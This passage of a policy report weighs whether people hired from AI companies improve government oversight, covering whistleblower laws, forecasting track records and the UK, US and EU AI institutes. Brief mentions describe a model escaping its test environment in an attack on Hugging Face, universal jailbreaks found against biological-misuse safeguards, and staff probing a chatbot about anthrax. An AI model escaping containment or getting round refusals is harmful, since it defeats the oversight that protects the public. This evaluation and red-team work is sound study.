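Her ranking is a problem for a government that hires former employees for their inside facts. Even if OpenAI released all of its former employees from the non-disparagement clause, confidentiality terms would still stop them from telling an agency what the company plans to train next. Those terms restrict skill much less, since people inevitably take it with them when they leave, but skill is also easier to find elsewhere. Judgement falls somewhere between. A former employee can probably say that a company's claim sounds wrong, but may get into difficulty if asked why.

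### Protection for people who speak

Laws passed since the 2024 dispute deal mainly with serious danger. Sayidali and colleagues note that California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers only if they warn of a catastrophe, meaning one that would kill or injure over 50 people or do $1 billion worth of damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments also narrowed who is eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

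A federal bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), would go further. It went to a Senate committee in May 2025 and would protect current and former employees who disclose violations of the law or a failure to respond to substantial dangers, according to Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). In June 2026 Coons and Senator Chuck Grassley proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act includes its own version of these protections.

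Sayidali and colleagues use the attack on Hugging Face to show the difference. Suppose an employee had seen beforehand that the model might escape its test environment, and had warned a government body. It is unclear whether current federal law would have protected the employee. California's law would have been little help unless the employee expected deaths or enormous damage. The federal bill requires only a "substantial and specific" danger, a standard that has applied to government employees for decades.

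These protections matter for regulation because the rules rely on companies to describe their own risks. Ziosi calls SB 53's approach "trust but verify", and New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Barnes told 80,000 Hours that such oversight needs people inside who would speak up if their company misled a regulator, and she thinks there may be too few of them. Someone who takes the best-paid and most comfortable job may be less inclined to risk it by speaking up, and she believes that companies select to some extent against people with very strong principles. Wiblin's impression was instead that they hired quite freely.

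Whistleblower laws do much less for former employees who want to give good advice. A company's schedule for its next model, or its reason for abandoning a training method, is usually not a danger to the public. A former employee who passed it on to a new employer in government would break a confidentiality agreement with no obvious protection.

### Loyalty and grievance

Former employees may still own shares in the company they are advising about. Barnes sold her OpenAI equity to avoid a real or apparent conflict with METR's work. She had to wait for one of the occasional chances to sell, and OpenAI didn't allow her to donate the shares or give them to another employee. An official who hires a former employee could reasonably ask about shares first.

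Former employees can be biased for reasons other than money. They may want to protect friends or justify the years they spent at the company. Some left in anger, and others, including Barnes and Brundage, now run organisations that would benefit from stricter rules. The accounts that reach the public are also unrepresentative, since someone who left on good terms for a quieter job has little reason to give interviews.

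One partial remedy is to give more weight to statements that don't help the speaker's case. Barnes called the companies "extremely irresponsible" compared with what society would want if it understood the risks. But she also told 80,000 Hours that they employ many good people who try hard to make things go well and that they do more than purely selfish companies would, which someone with only a grievance would probably have left out.

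A regulator with legal powers can also use testimony to decide what to request. If a former employee reports that a safety filter was off for months, the regulator can demand the logs and check the claim against them, so it no longer matters much whether the employee was bitter. However, naming the filter may itself breach the employee's confidentiality agreement.

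## Forecasting tests: whether insiders predict AI progress better

Frontier knowledge includes knowing what a company will do next, so people who have it ought to forecast AI progress better than people who don't. A regulator can check a former employee's claim about a safety filter against the company's logs, but has to wait to check a claim about next year's models. Researchers have been collecting forecasts of AI progress since 2022, and enough of the deadlines have passed to score some of them.

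### How to score a forecast

For a yes-or-no question, the usual measure is the Brier score:

$$(p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability the forecaster gave, and $o$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. The rule rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is $q$ but reports $p$, their expected penalty is

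$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

which is smallest when $p = q$, so exaggerating in either direction costs points on average.

Forecasters usually predict a quantity, such as a test score, by giving a median and a range. The penalty grows with the distance from the true figure, and it grows faster on the side the forecaster thought unlikely. For example, if a forecaster gives a 25% chance of a result below 40, each point below 40 adds three times as much to the penalty as each point above it.

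The result of one forecast says little about a forecaster's skill, because an event given a 10% chance should still happen one time in ten. More questions help, but the outcomes of AI questions tend to be correlated. When models improve quickly, someone who is simply optimistic about AI progress will beat a cautious forecaster on nearly all of them, so twenty questions may amount to only two or three independent tests. A good score can therefore come from inside information, close attention to public trends, or optimism in a year of rapid progress.

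### Experts before ChatGPT

In the summer and autumn of 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about world politics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. Four of them concerned what AI could do, and both groups thought the actual results unlikely:

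| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four, though both groups did badly. On the Olympiad question, the probabilities in the table would give Brier scores of about 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, both much worse than a forecast of 50% would score.

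The climate questions suggest that the AI experts' lead came more from enthusiasm for their own subject than from foresight. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also overestimated carbon capture by more than superforecasters did. Specialists in both fields expected faster progress than the generalists did, but only AI sped up, so only the AI experts were closer to the truth.

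Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The best and worst of the participant groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. (Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which favours such algorithms.)

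The 2022 tournament can't show whether insiders predict AI progress better, because it grouped its experts by field and not by employer. Its AI experts could have included professors who had never seen an unreleased model.

### Industry staff on the expert panel

The institute's newer project includes people from the companies. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys, begun in June 2025, of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The organisers pay prizes for accuracy under rules that reward honest answers.

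The industry group's forecasts didn't stand out, though they should have if working in the industry gave people a clearer view of what was coming. Murphy and colleagues compared each pair of expert groups on each question about progress and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of the 408 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about 20. They call this similar to chance. The count is a little higher than that, but the comparisons overlap so much that the excess may mean nothing.

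This result is weaker evidence about insiders than it looks, because the comparisons treat industry as a single group and only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. A separate analysis of those 20 people would be likely to detect a difference from the other 319 experts only if it were at least about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

Staff of the leading AI companies were also less likely to take part, making up 18% of the people invited but 8% of those who replied. They may have been busy, but some may also have worried about revealing confidential information. An employee who has seen the next model's test results would give some of them away by forecasting the best score at the end of the year. The employees with the most relevant information may therefore stay out, or answer as if they didn't have it.

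A separate survey that ended in February 2026 had a similar result. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) recruited 27 research and engineering staff from organisations that develop frontier models and from well-funded AI start-ups, along with economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Every group thought a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, was the least likely of three. The AI experts (the 27 plus 25 policy researchers) disagreed widely. The middle half of their probabilities for the slowest scenario ranged from 16.5% to 60%.

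The panel's short-range questions would be a better place to look for inside information. In a survey that closed on 20 December 2025, the median expert expected the best model of 2026 to solve 14% of the problems on a hard programming test, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly afterwards, which is five of only 15 problems. An OpenAI employee who had seen the model's internal results could have avoided that underestimate, but the institute hasn't published how OpenAI's employees answered.

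Something similar happened in the spring. METR measures the longest software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with an 80% success rate. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

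Superforecasters, who have no special access to AI companies, seem to have learned from such surprises at least as quickly as the experts. In 2025, when the two groups disagreed, the superforecasters usually expected less progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. They had also raised their estimates of AI's eventual impact on society by about twice as much as the experts had.

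### Odds on a Millennium Prize Problem

Murphy and colleagues asked their panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. This was the panel's most famous question, and it has already been answered. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven mathematical problems in 2000, and people had solved only one by 2025. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. All the groups, including the public, gave similar forecasts.

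On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow, after 88 hours of work. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI in about six weeks (Daily Baltic, *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed*, 2026).

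The experts' 60% forecast looks reasonable given these results only because it extended to 2040. They gave a 10% chance of a solution before the end of 2027 and a 50% chance of one between 2028 and 2040. The 10% forecast earns a Brier penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.16 for the 60% forecast. A single event that was given a 10% chance would be weak evidence of poor forecasting, but AI solved two of these problems within eleven weeks. The median AI researcher in a December 2024 survey did worse, expecting AI to need until about 2054 to solve a problem of this kind.

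Forecasters who gave high odds mostly cited a public statement from January 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He said that his company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem and would do it within a year or a year and a half. Forecasters who gave low odds generally didn't mention the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. One preferred the view of the Clay institute's president that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about such problems.

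Hassabis predicted that Navier–Stokes would be solved about two months earlier than it was, and he was wrong about which company would solve it. People who trusted him were therefore partly lucky. Although the prediction came from an insider, anyone could have read it in a newspaper, but it was difficult to decide whether to believe it.

### Enthusiasts forecast 2025

The best evidence on how well people can forecast AI by following it closely comes from a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. The site recruited people through its newsletter and social media, and mostly reached keen followers of AI. In the survey, 421 people forecast where several measures would stand at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, later helped score the forecasts. Nearly three-quarters of respondents said they had professional or academic experience with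 AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is an expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
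| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Two of the benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, and two more were close. Optimism doesn't fully explain this accuracy, because the forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench, and those who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later. Most seem to have extrapolated from recent gains.

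They were much too low on revenue. Part of the reason was a stale starting figure, which is the sort of thing an insider could have corrected. The $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the stale figure. The same growth from the correct figure gives

$$3.4 \times 6.4 \approx 22$$

so knowing the companies' current accounts would have closed about two-fifths of the gap. The rest was growth of 4.8 times in a year, which few people anywhere seem to have expected.

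FrontierMath has two figures because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open (30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025). *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) points out that this makes it possible to compare answers from before and after the announcement. For about three weeks, until the announcement, people at OpenAI who had seen o3's results had a large advantage because they knew that the record on one of the questions was about to rise from 2% to 24%.

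### Two people who left OpenAI

Surveys can't follow particular people out of a company, but two of OpenAI's former employees have published forecasts detailed enough to check.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI until the company fired him in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay which called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI would do the work of an AI researcher. Its central argument was an extrapolation. Computing power for the largest training runs had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms were adding about as much again. Together these make a full order of magnitude:

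$$10^{0.5} \times 10^{0.5} = 10$$

At that rate, four years would bring another leap in effective compute like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

His forecasts have held up well. Compute grew at roughly the rate he described, and investment exceeded his projections. The date he gave for automated researchers is still a year away. His revenue forecast was a little early. He extrapolated from a trend that a big technology company would be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had reached that rate together by July, but neither had on its own.

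His clearest miss was expecting the leading companies' private algorithms to give them a growing advantage and make it much harder for open models to keep up. The best models did stay closed, but open ones have remained only months behind. So he did best when he extended public trends and worst when he judged the value of companies' secrets, where a former employee might expect to have an edge. He also wrote that the essay rested on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. Its success is therefore weak evidence that inside information improves forecasts, unless the gossip contained a lot of it.

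Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, has the longer forecasting record. He published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, before he joined OpenAI. It described companies chaining language models together to do longer tasks, and people relying on AI assistants. It gave AI propaganda a larger role than it has had so far, but much of the rest looks accurate today.

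In April 2025, a year after leaving, he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Most of the co-authors had never worked at a frontier company. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, ranks it among the most accurate forecasts of the period because events have moved 70–90% as fast as it described. At that pace, an event the scenario placed in October 2027 would happen between January and November 2028. The scenario was too cautious about money, though. Its leading company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion.

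*AI 2027* presented its scenario as the single most likely course of events, but its authors' median dates were later. Their group, the AI Futures Project, pushed those dates later during 2025 and then moved them earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Before that update, the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main new evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research. Such a speedup happens inside a company, and METR needed private data to assess it at Anthropic. The estimate changed the forecasts of people who had left the industry years before or had never worked in it.

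People tend to remember former insiders whose predictions came true and forget the rest. If 200 former employees each made one bold prediction with a 5% chance of coming true (both numbers are invented), about ten would be right and would seem to have unusual foresight. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo made many connected predictions, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but nobody has scored the predictions of a full list of people who left AI companies.

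### What company leaders predicted

Nobody has better access than the people in charge, and they have expected much faster progress than the expert panel. They have also disagreed with one another:

- Elon Musk of xAI wrote in December 2024 that AI would increasingly likely surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things.
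- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can, before President Trump's second term ends in January 2029.
- Demis Hassabis said in August 2025 that it might take five to ten years.

All four could see unreleased models and their companies' plans, yet their predicted dates range from 2025 to 2035. Different definitions may explain some of that spread, but they can't explain all of it. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

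How well company leaders have predicted AI progress depends on how their predictions are scored. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records whether each prediction came true by its date. By September 2026 it had graded five well-known predictions, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. Company leaders made three of the four that failed: Musk's prediction about 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code.

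Todd asks instead how late the predictions were, and concludes that the leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while almost everyone else expected progress to be slower than it was. His rule of thumb is that what leaders expect in six months takes six to 18 months. Amodei's March 2025 prediction about code, which he expected to come true in three to six months, barely fits. Eighteen months later, according to an Anthropic securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's own code contributions, though Amodei had seemed to be talking about programming in general.

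Todd's way of counting is more useful for planning, because being a year late is a smaller mistake than the one the expert panel made on FrontierMath. The panel's median forecast for the end of 2030 was 75%, but the best model had reached 94% by September 2026. However, Todd's count also makes the leaders look better than it should. Many of their statements are too vague to score, and Todd has some reason to find that the optimists were right, since he had argued in early 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030.

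Leaders also gain from being believed, because forecasts of rapid progress attract investors and staff. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Self-interest gives everyone else a reason to ignore a forecast, even though it doesn't make the forecast wrong, and overstatement strengthens that reason. One member of the expert panel called Amodei's prediction about code "a fantastic dud". The criticism was fair at the time, and it probably encouraged some people to discount later claims by company leaders, such as Hassabis's remark about Navier–Stokes.

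### Access or attention

None of these tests finds that insiders forecast better, but most of them would have missed a modest advantage. If Shlegeris is right that a job at an AI company is worth about two and a half months of foresight, the advantage would be invisible on a question about 2040. It could be large on a fast-moving benchmark with a near deadline. FrontierMath scores rose from about 40% to 94% in the first nine months of 2026, or six points a month, so two and a half months of foresight would have been worth

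$$6 \times 2.5 = 15$$

percentage points. An advantage of that size should be easy to find in the panel's data if enough frontier staff have answered and the organisers separate them from the rest of the industry.

A better test would have staff at two companies, and some well-informed outsiders, forecast both companies' next models a few months ahead. If staff beat the outsiders only on their own company's model, that would show that inside information helps. If they did equally well on the rival's model, skill or close attention would be the more likely explanation. Some questions should cover areas where progress might disappoint, so that forecasters can't score well just by being optimistic.

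So far, following public trends has a better forecasting record than having inside information. The AI Digest's enthusiasts predicted the FrontierMath result to within a point a year ahead. Todd, an outsider, improved his forecasts during 2025 by correcting two mistakes, neither of which took inside information to fix. He had hedged between the old rate of progress and the faster one that began in 2024. He had also failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

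The first of those mistakes suggests where an insider might help. In early 2025 outsiders could see that progress had sped up, but they couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. Someone who had worked on the new reasoning models might have known how much further the method could go. Forecasts that extend a trend fail when the trend changes, and the people running the experiments are likely to notice a change first. They can be wrong about that too, and nobody has yet asked enough insiders for on-the-record forecasts with deadlines to find out how often they are.

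## Case reports: governments that hired from AI companies

Governments have hired from AI companies without waiting for proof that insiders forecast better. In 2023 Britain began hiring people from AI companies and universities to test frontier models, and for a while it published a running total of their experience. In April 2026 the United States picked a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher to run its own testing centre, then dropped him within days. The two countries differed too much in budgets, politics and access to models for a comparison to measure how much former company staff helped. The cases are better evidence of what such staff do in government and what obstacles they face.

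### Britain counts the years

In June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had one frontier AI researcher among its roughly 1,500 civil servants. Nitarshan Rajkumar had three years' experience and had paused his PhD that April to join. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived in June to chair a new unit that would test frontier models. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that after 11 weeks its researchers had more than 50 years of collective experience, and offered this as a measure of what the state could do in frontier AI.

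In its second report, at the end of October 2023, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) reported a total of 150 years of experience. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Hogarth (2024) called the total the institute's "core KPI" (key performance indicator) and reported that it had reached 168 years by January 2024.

The calculation is simple. If the team has $N$ members and each has $y_i$ years of experience, the total is

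$$Y = y_1 + y_2 + \dots + y_N$$

If time in government counts and nobody joins or leaves, a total of $Y$ years among $N$ researchers becomes $Y + N$ a year later. The institute had 23 technical researchers in February 2024, so they could have added 23 years by February 2025 just by staying, while whatever they knew about a former employer's plans would have become a year older. The total falls when somebody leaves, but it doesn't account for this aging of knowledge.

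The total also counts every year equally. If the 23 researchers account for all 168 years, they averaged about seven each, which puts the average start in early 2017, before OpenAI had built its first GPT model. A professor with a decade of machine-learning research might have added ten times as much to the total as someone who had spent one year training the newest model at a leading company. The reports don't define frontier AI research either. The people behind the first 50 years included researchers from two nonprofits, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, so readers can't work out from the total how long anyone had worked inside a company.

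Total years of experience was still a reasonable rough measure for a new organisation. The rise from three years to 50 was a real change, and having to publish such a number gives a unit a reason to hire experienced people quickly. The measure's faults mattered more as the team grew. It seems to have fallen out of use by May 2024, because the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) gives no total and instead gives the number of technical researchers, which was more than 30.

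### Who came, and on what terms

The best-known recruits from companies were Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving. Leung joined in October 2023 from OpenAI, where she had led work on governing AGI, including safety protocols for future models. Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and became a research director in early 2024. Other early staff had worked at DeepMind and Microsoft.

Much of the leadership also came from universities. The other two research directors, Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield, were Oxford academics, and Gal kept his university post. David Krueger of Cambridge spent six months helping to set up the research programme and then returned to academia.

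Some inside knowledge came through contracts and advice rather than hiring. ARC Evals (later METR), an early partner, had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's Codex, ran the work at another partner, the security firm Trail of Bits. Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language-model alignment team, sat on the advisory board with the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

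The Frontier AI Taskforce said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government. Pay for machine-learning researchers had "ballooned", and researchers also valued the prestige of the leading organisations and what they could learn there. It is hard for a government to offer the same chance to learn, and a researcher who leaves a frontier company may worry that their knowledge will go out of date and make them worth less to later employers. The taskforce said it could not compete on compensation but could compete "on mission".

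The government also relaxed its hiring rules. Civil servants are normally hired through open competition, but top AI researchers expect to start about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the compromise. The Commission, which polices fair recruitment, gave the institute "class approvals", which let it hire several people for one type of role without seeking approval for each. In return, the institute must give candidates technical and behavioural interviews, report on its use of the approvals, and accept publication of its senior appointments.

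The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 such appointments to the institute in 2025. All were temporary appointments of 24 months, the longest the government can employ an expert without competition to meet an urgent need, according to Gould's *Civil Servants* (2025). Everyone listed has a salary or grade in the second tier of the senior civil service, normally the level of a director, but several are research or software engineers. So Britain seems to pay some engineers about as much as the officials who run directorates. They could still earn more in the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

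### What the institute does with them

The AI Security Institute says that by mid-2026 it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. DSIT has set aside £240 million for the institute in its research budget for the four years to 2030, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October.

Most of its work is testing. Beaumont's *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) reports that its staff had tested more than 30 frontier models by the end of 2025. In red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic, they found dozens of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse, including new "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get round a model's refusals on almost any request. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four of the staff asking a chatbot in several ways how to make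 anthrax, then turning to their own algorithm when it refused.

The institute also measures trends. It found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. A foreign-policy official would find this useful, and the institute learned it by running tests, without anyone having to reveal a company's secrets.

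Of the institute's work, its software has spread furthest. Several other national institutes, including the American one, use Inspect, a free program for running evaluations. Inspect also preserves some of what the staff know. If an engineer writes a good test and then leaves, a colleague can still run it on new models, though the colleague may be less good at interpreting the score.

### What the alumni added

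Very little of the UK AI Security Institute's record required experience at OpenAI or DeepMind. Security researchers can break into systems, academics can design experiments, and several nonprofits were testing language models before the British government was. The institute tests unreleased models because companies agreed to let it, and it could have made those agreements with a staff of academics.

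Alumni of AI companies made the most visible difference to recruitment. In July 2023 a potential recruit told Hogarth's team that they might get some good people, but probably never someone like Geoffrey Irving. Seven months later the team had recruited him, and Hogarth used the institute's four best-known names, two from companies and two from Oxford, to advertise its vacancies. Recruits were attracted partly by the chance to learn from these people, which partly makes up for what they give up by leaving a company. However, a famous academic can attract people for the same reason.

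Contacts probably helped as well. On a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area, Hogarth found AI researchers who were urging others to join the taskforce and using their goodwill with company leaders to promote it. A government whose staff were unknown to AI researchers would have had less of this help, although the researchers who gave it were not government employees.

Leung's record best shows what happens to an insider over time. She became chief technology officer and later the Prime Minister's adviser on AI, then gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) credits her with building up the institute's research, helping to shape policy on advanced AI, securing an AI agreement with Ukraine and setting up zones for AI data centres. An able civil servant who had never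 worked in technology could have done the last two. Building the research team took judgement about people and problems, which she may well have developed at OpenAI, but nothing on the list depended on knowing what OpenAI was planning in 2023.

The public record may omit the most distinctive contributions of people hired from AI companies. Suppose a former employee reads a company's safety case, recognises a test that her old team never trusted, and asks for a better one. The institute would have good reason not to publicise this, and her confidentiality agreement might forbid her to explain it. The record is therefore biased towards contributions that other people could have made.

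The institute's job advertisements avoid that bias, since they describe what it needs. In *Chief Research Officer*, an advertisement for a co-leader, the AI Security Institute asks for a record of original research in frontier AI and the credibility to deal directly with the companies, but not for experience of working at one. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reports that in 2023 the taskforce wanted senior engineers with excellent knowledge of training, deploying "and/or" evaluating current systems, and plenty of people outside frontier companies can evaluate such systems.

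### What the British institute couldn't do

Access to models was a bigger obstacle than expertise in Britain. In May 2024, Research Professional News reported that a committee of MPs had praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team but expressed "major concern" that it couldn't get access to developers' future models. Access has since improved a great deal, but it still depends on the companies' goodwill because no law requires them to provide it.

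In September 2026 the White House asked the leading AI companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, access resumed after 17 days. Until then, none of Britain's more than 100 technical staff could test the new models, even though some had helped build earlier ones at the same companies. Frequent interruptions would probably also make hiring harder, since early access to models is one of the few things the institute can offer researchers that most other employers can't.

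Getting knowledge from the institute to the rest of the state is another problem. Its directors can write directly to the Prime Minister, as de Zoete and Burnikell did at the end of November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). MPs had the greatest need for someone to explain what current models can do, but they have had more trouble reaching the institute's staff, who were best able to explain it and worked in the same city. The Business and Trade Committee complained in September that it had asked in July to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and work, waited almost two months for a response, and then got a date in a parliamentary recess.

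### The American centre loses two directors

The American equivalent began as the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns to run it.

Burns was a very good test of the case for hiring AI company alumni. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and had only recently left Anthropic. He could also have qualified as an academic candidate, because as a student he had helped create MATH and MMLU, two of the benchmarks on which the 2022 forecasters tried to predict scores.

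Burns was out within days, but accounts of how it happened differ. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that he had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal*, writes that the Commerce Department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the paperwork for new staff. A department official thanked him for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

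Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. If the Post was right, the experience that made Burns useful to the centre also disqualified him. Nobody seems to have accused him personally of a conflict of interest.

His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. Fall knew how federal science works, which is valuable in a small agency that needs money and allies. He resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary, and Axios' *Scoop* reported in July that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November there was still no new director, and Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering, was acting director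 while also running the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets. METR used about $400,000 of computing credits in its investigation at OpenAI, so the centre's whole budget would cover the computing for 25 such investigations, with nothing left for salaries. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) also describes staff departures. By August the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports on particular AI systems, and Congress was asking why.

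It now has another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politics influence which results the centre publishes and how. Others think it could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. Both could be right, but as long as the centre publishes nothing, people outside government can't check whether anyone has altered its findings.

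The American case therefore provides almost no evidence of what an insider could have contributed, because the insider never got to start. It does show that hiring former AI company employees carries a political risk that hiring professors mostly doesn't. If a government falls out with a company, everyone who used to work there looks suspect. Because there are so few frontier companies, a dispute with one of them rules out a large share of the people with recent experience.

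### Brussels has the powers but fewer people

The EU's AI Office has the legal powers that the British institute lacks, but its evaluation unit of 36 people is about a third the size of the institute's technical staff.

The EU AI Office's record of hiring from AI companies is hard to assess, because there is no equivalent of Hogarth's progress reports, which named recruits and their former employers. The EU's staff regulations make such hiring harder, since they normally require employees to be EU citizens. This excludes most of the Americans and, since Brexit, most of the Britons who work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The office can also draw on a scientific panel that can warn it about risks from particular models. The AI Act requires panel members to be independent of AI providers, so current employees can't join, and a former employee who still owned shares might have trouble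 qualifying.

The AI Office may need inside experience more than the British institute does, because its enforcement officials have to judge what companies say about themselves and get few chances to practise. No one knows whether former AI company employees would do this better than the office's existing staff. If the office has hired any, the best evidence on this would be the questions it sends to companies, which are mostly confidential.

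### Conflicts of interest

Burns's critics, if the Post's account is right, objected to where he had worked before. Most research on the revolving door between regulators and industry is about the jobs officials take after leaving government, and the results are mixed. Von Knebel's *Bridging the Expertise Gap* cites studies in which companies preferred to hire regulators who had been tougher than average, presumably because toughness was a sign of competence. On that evidence, an official who hopes to work at OpenAI has a reason to test its models well. But the paper also cites evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry during their last year in office.

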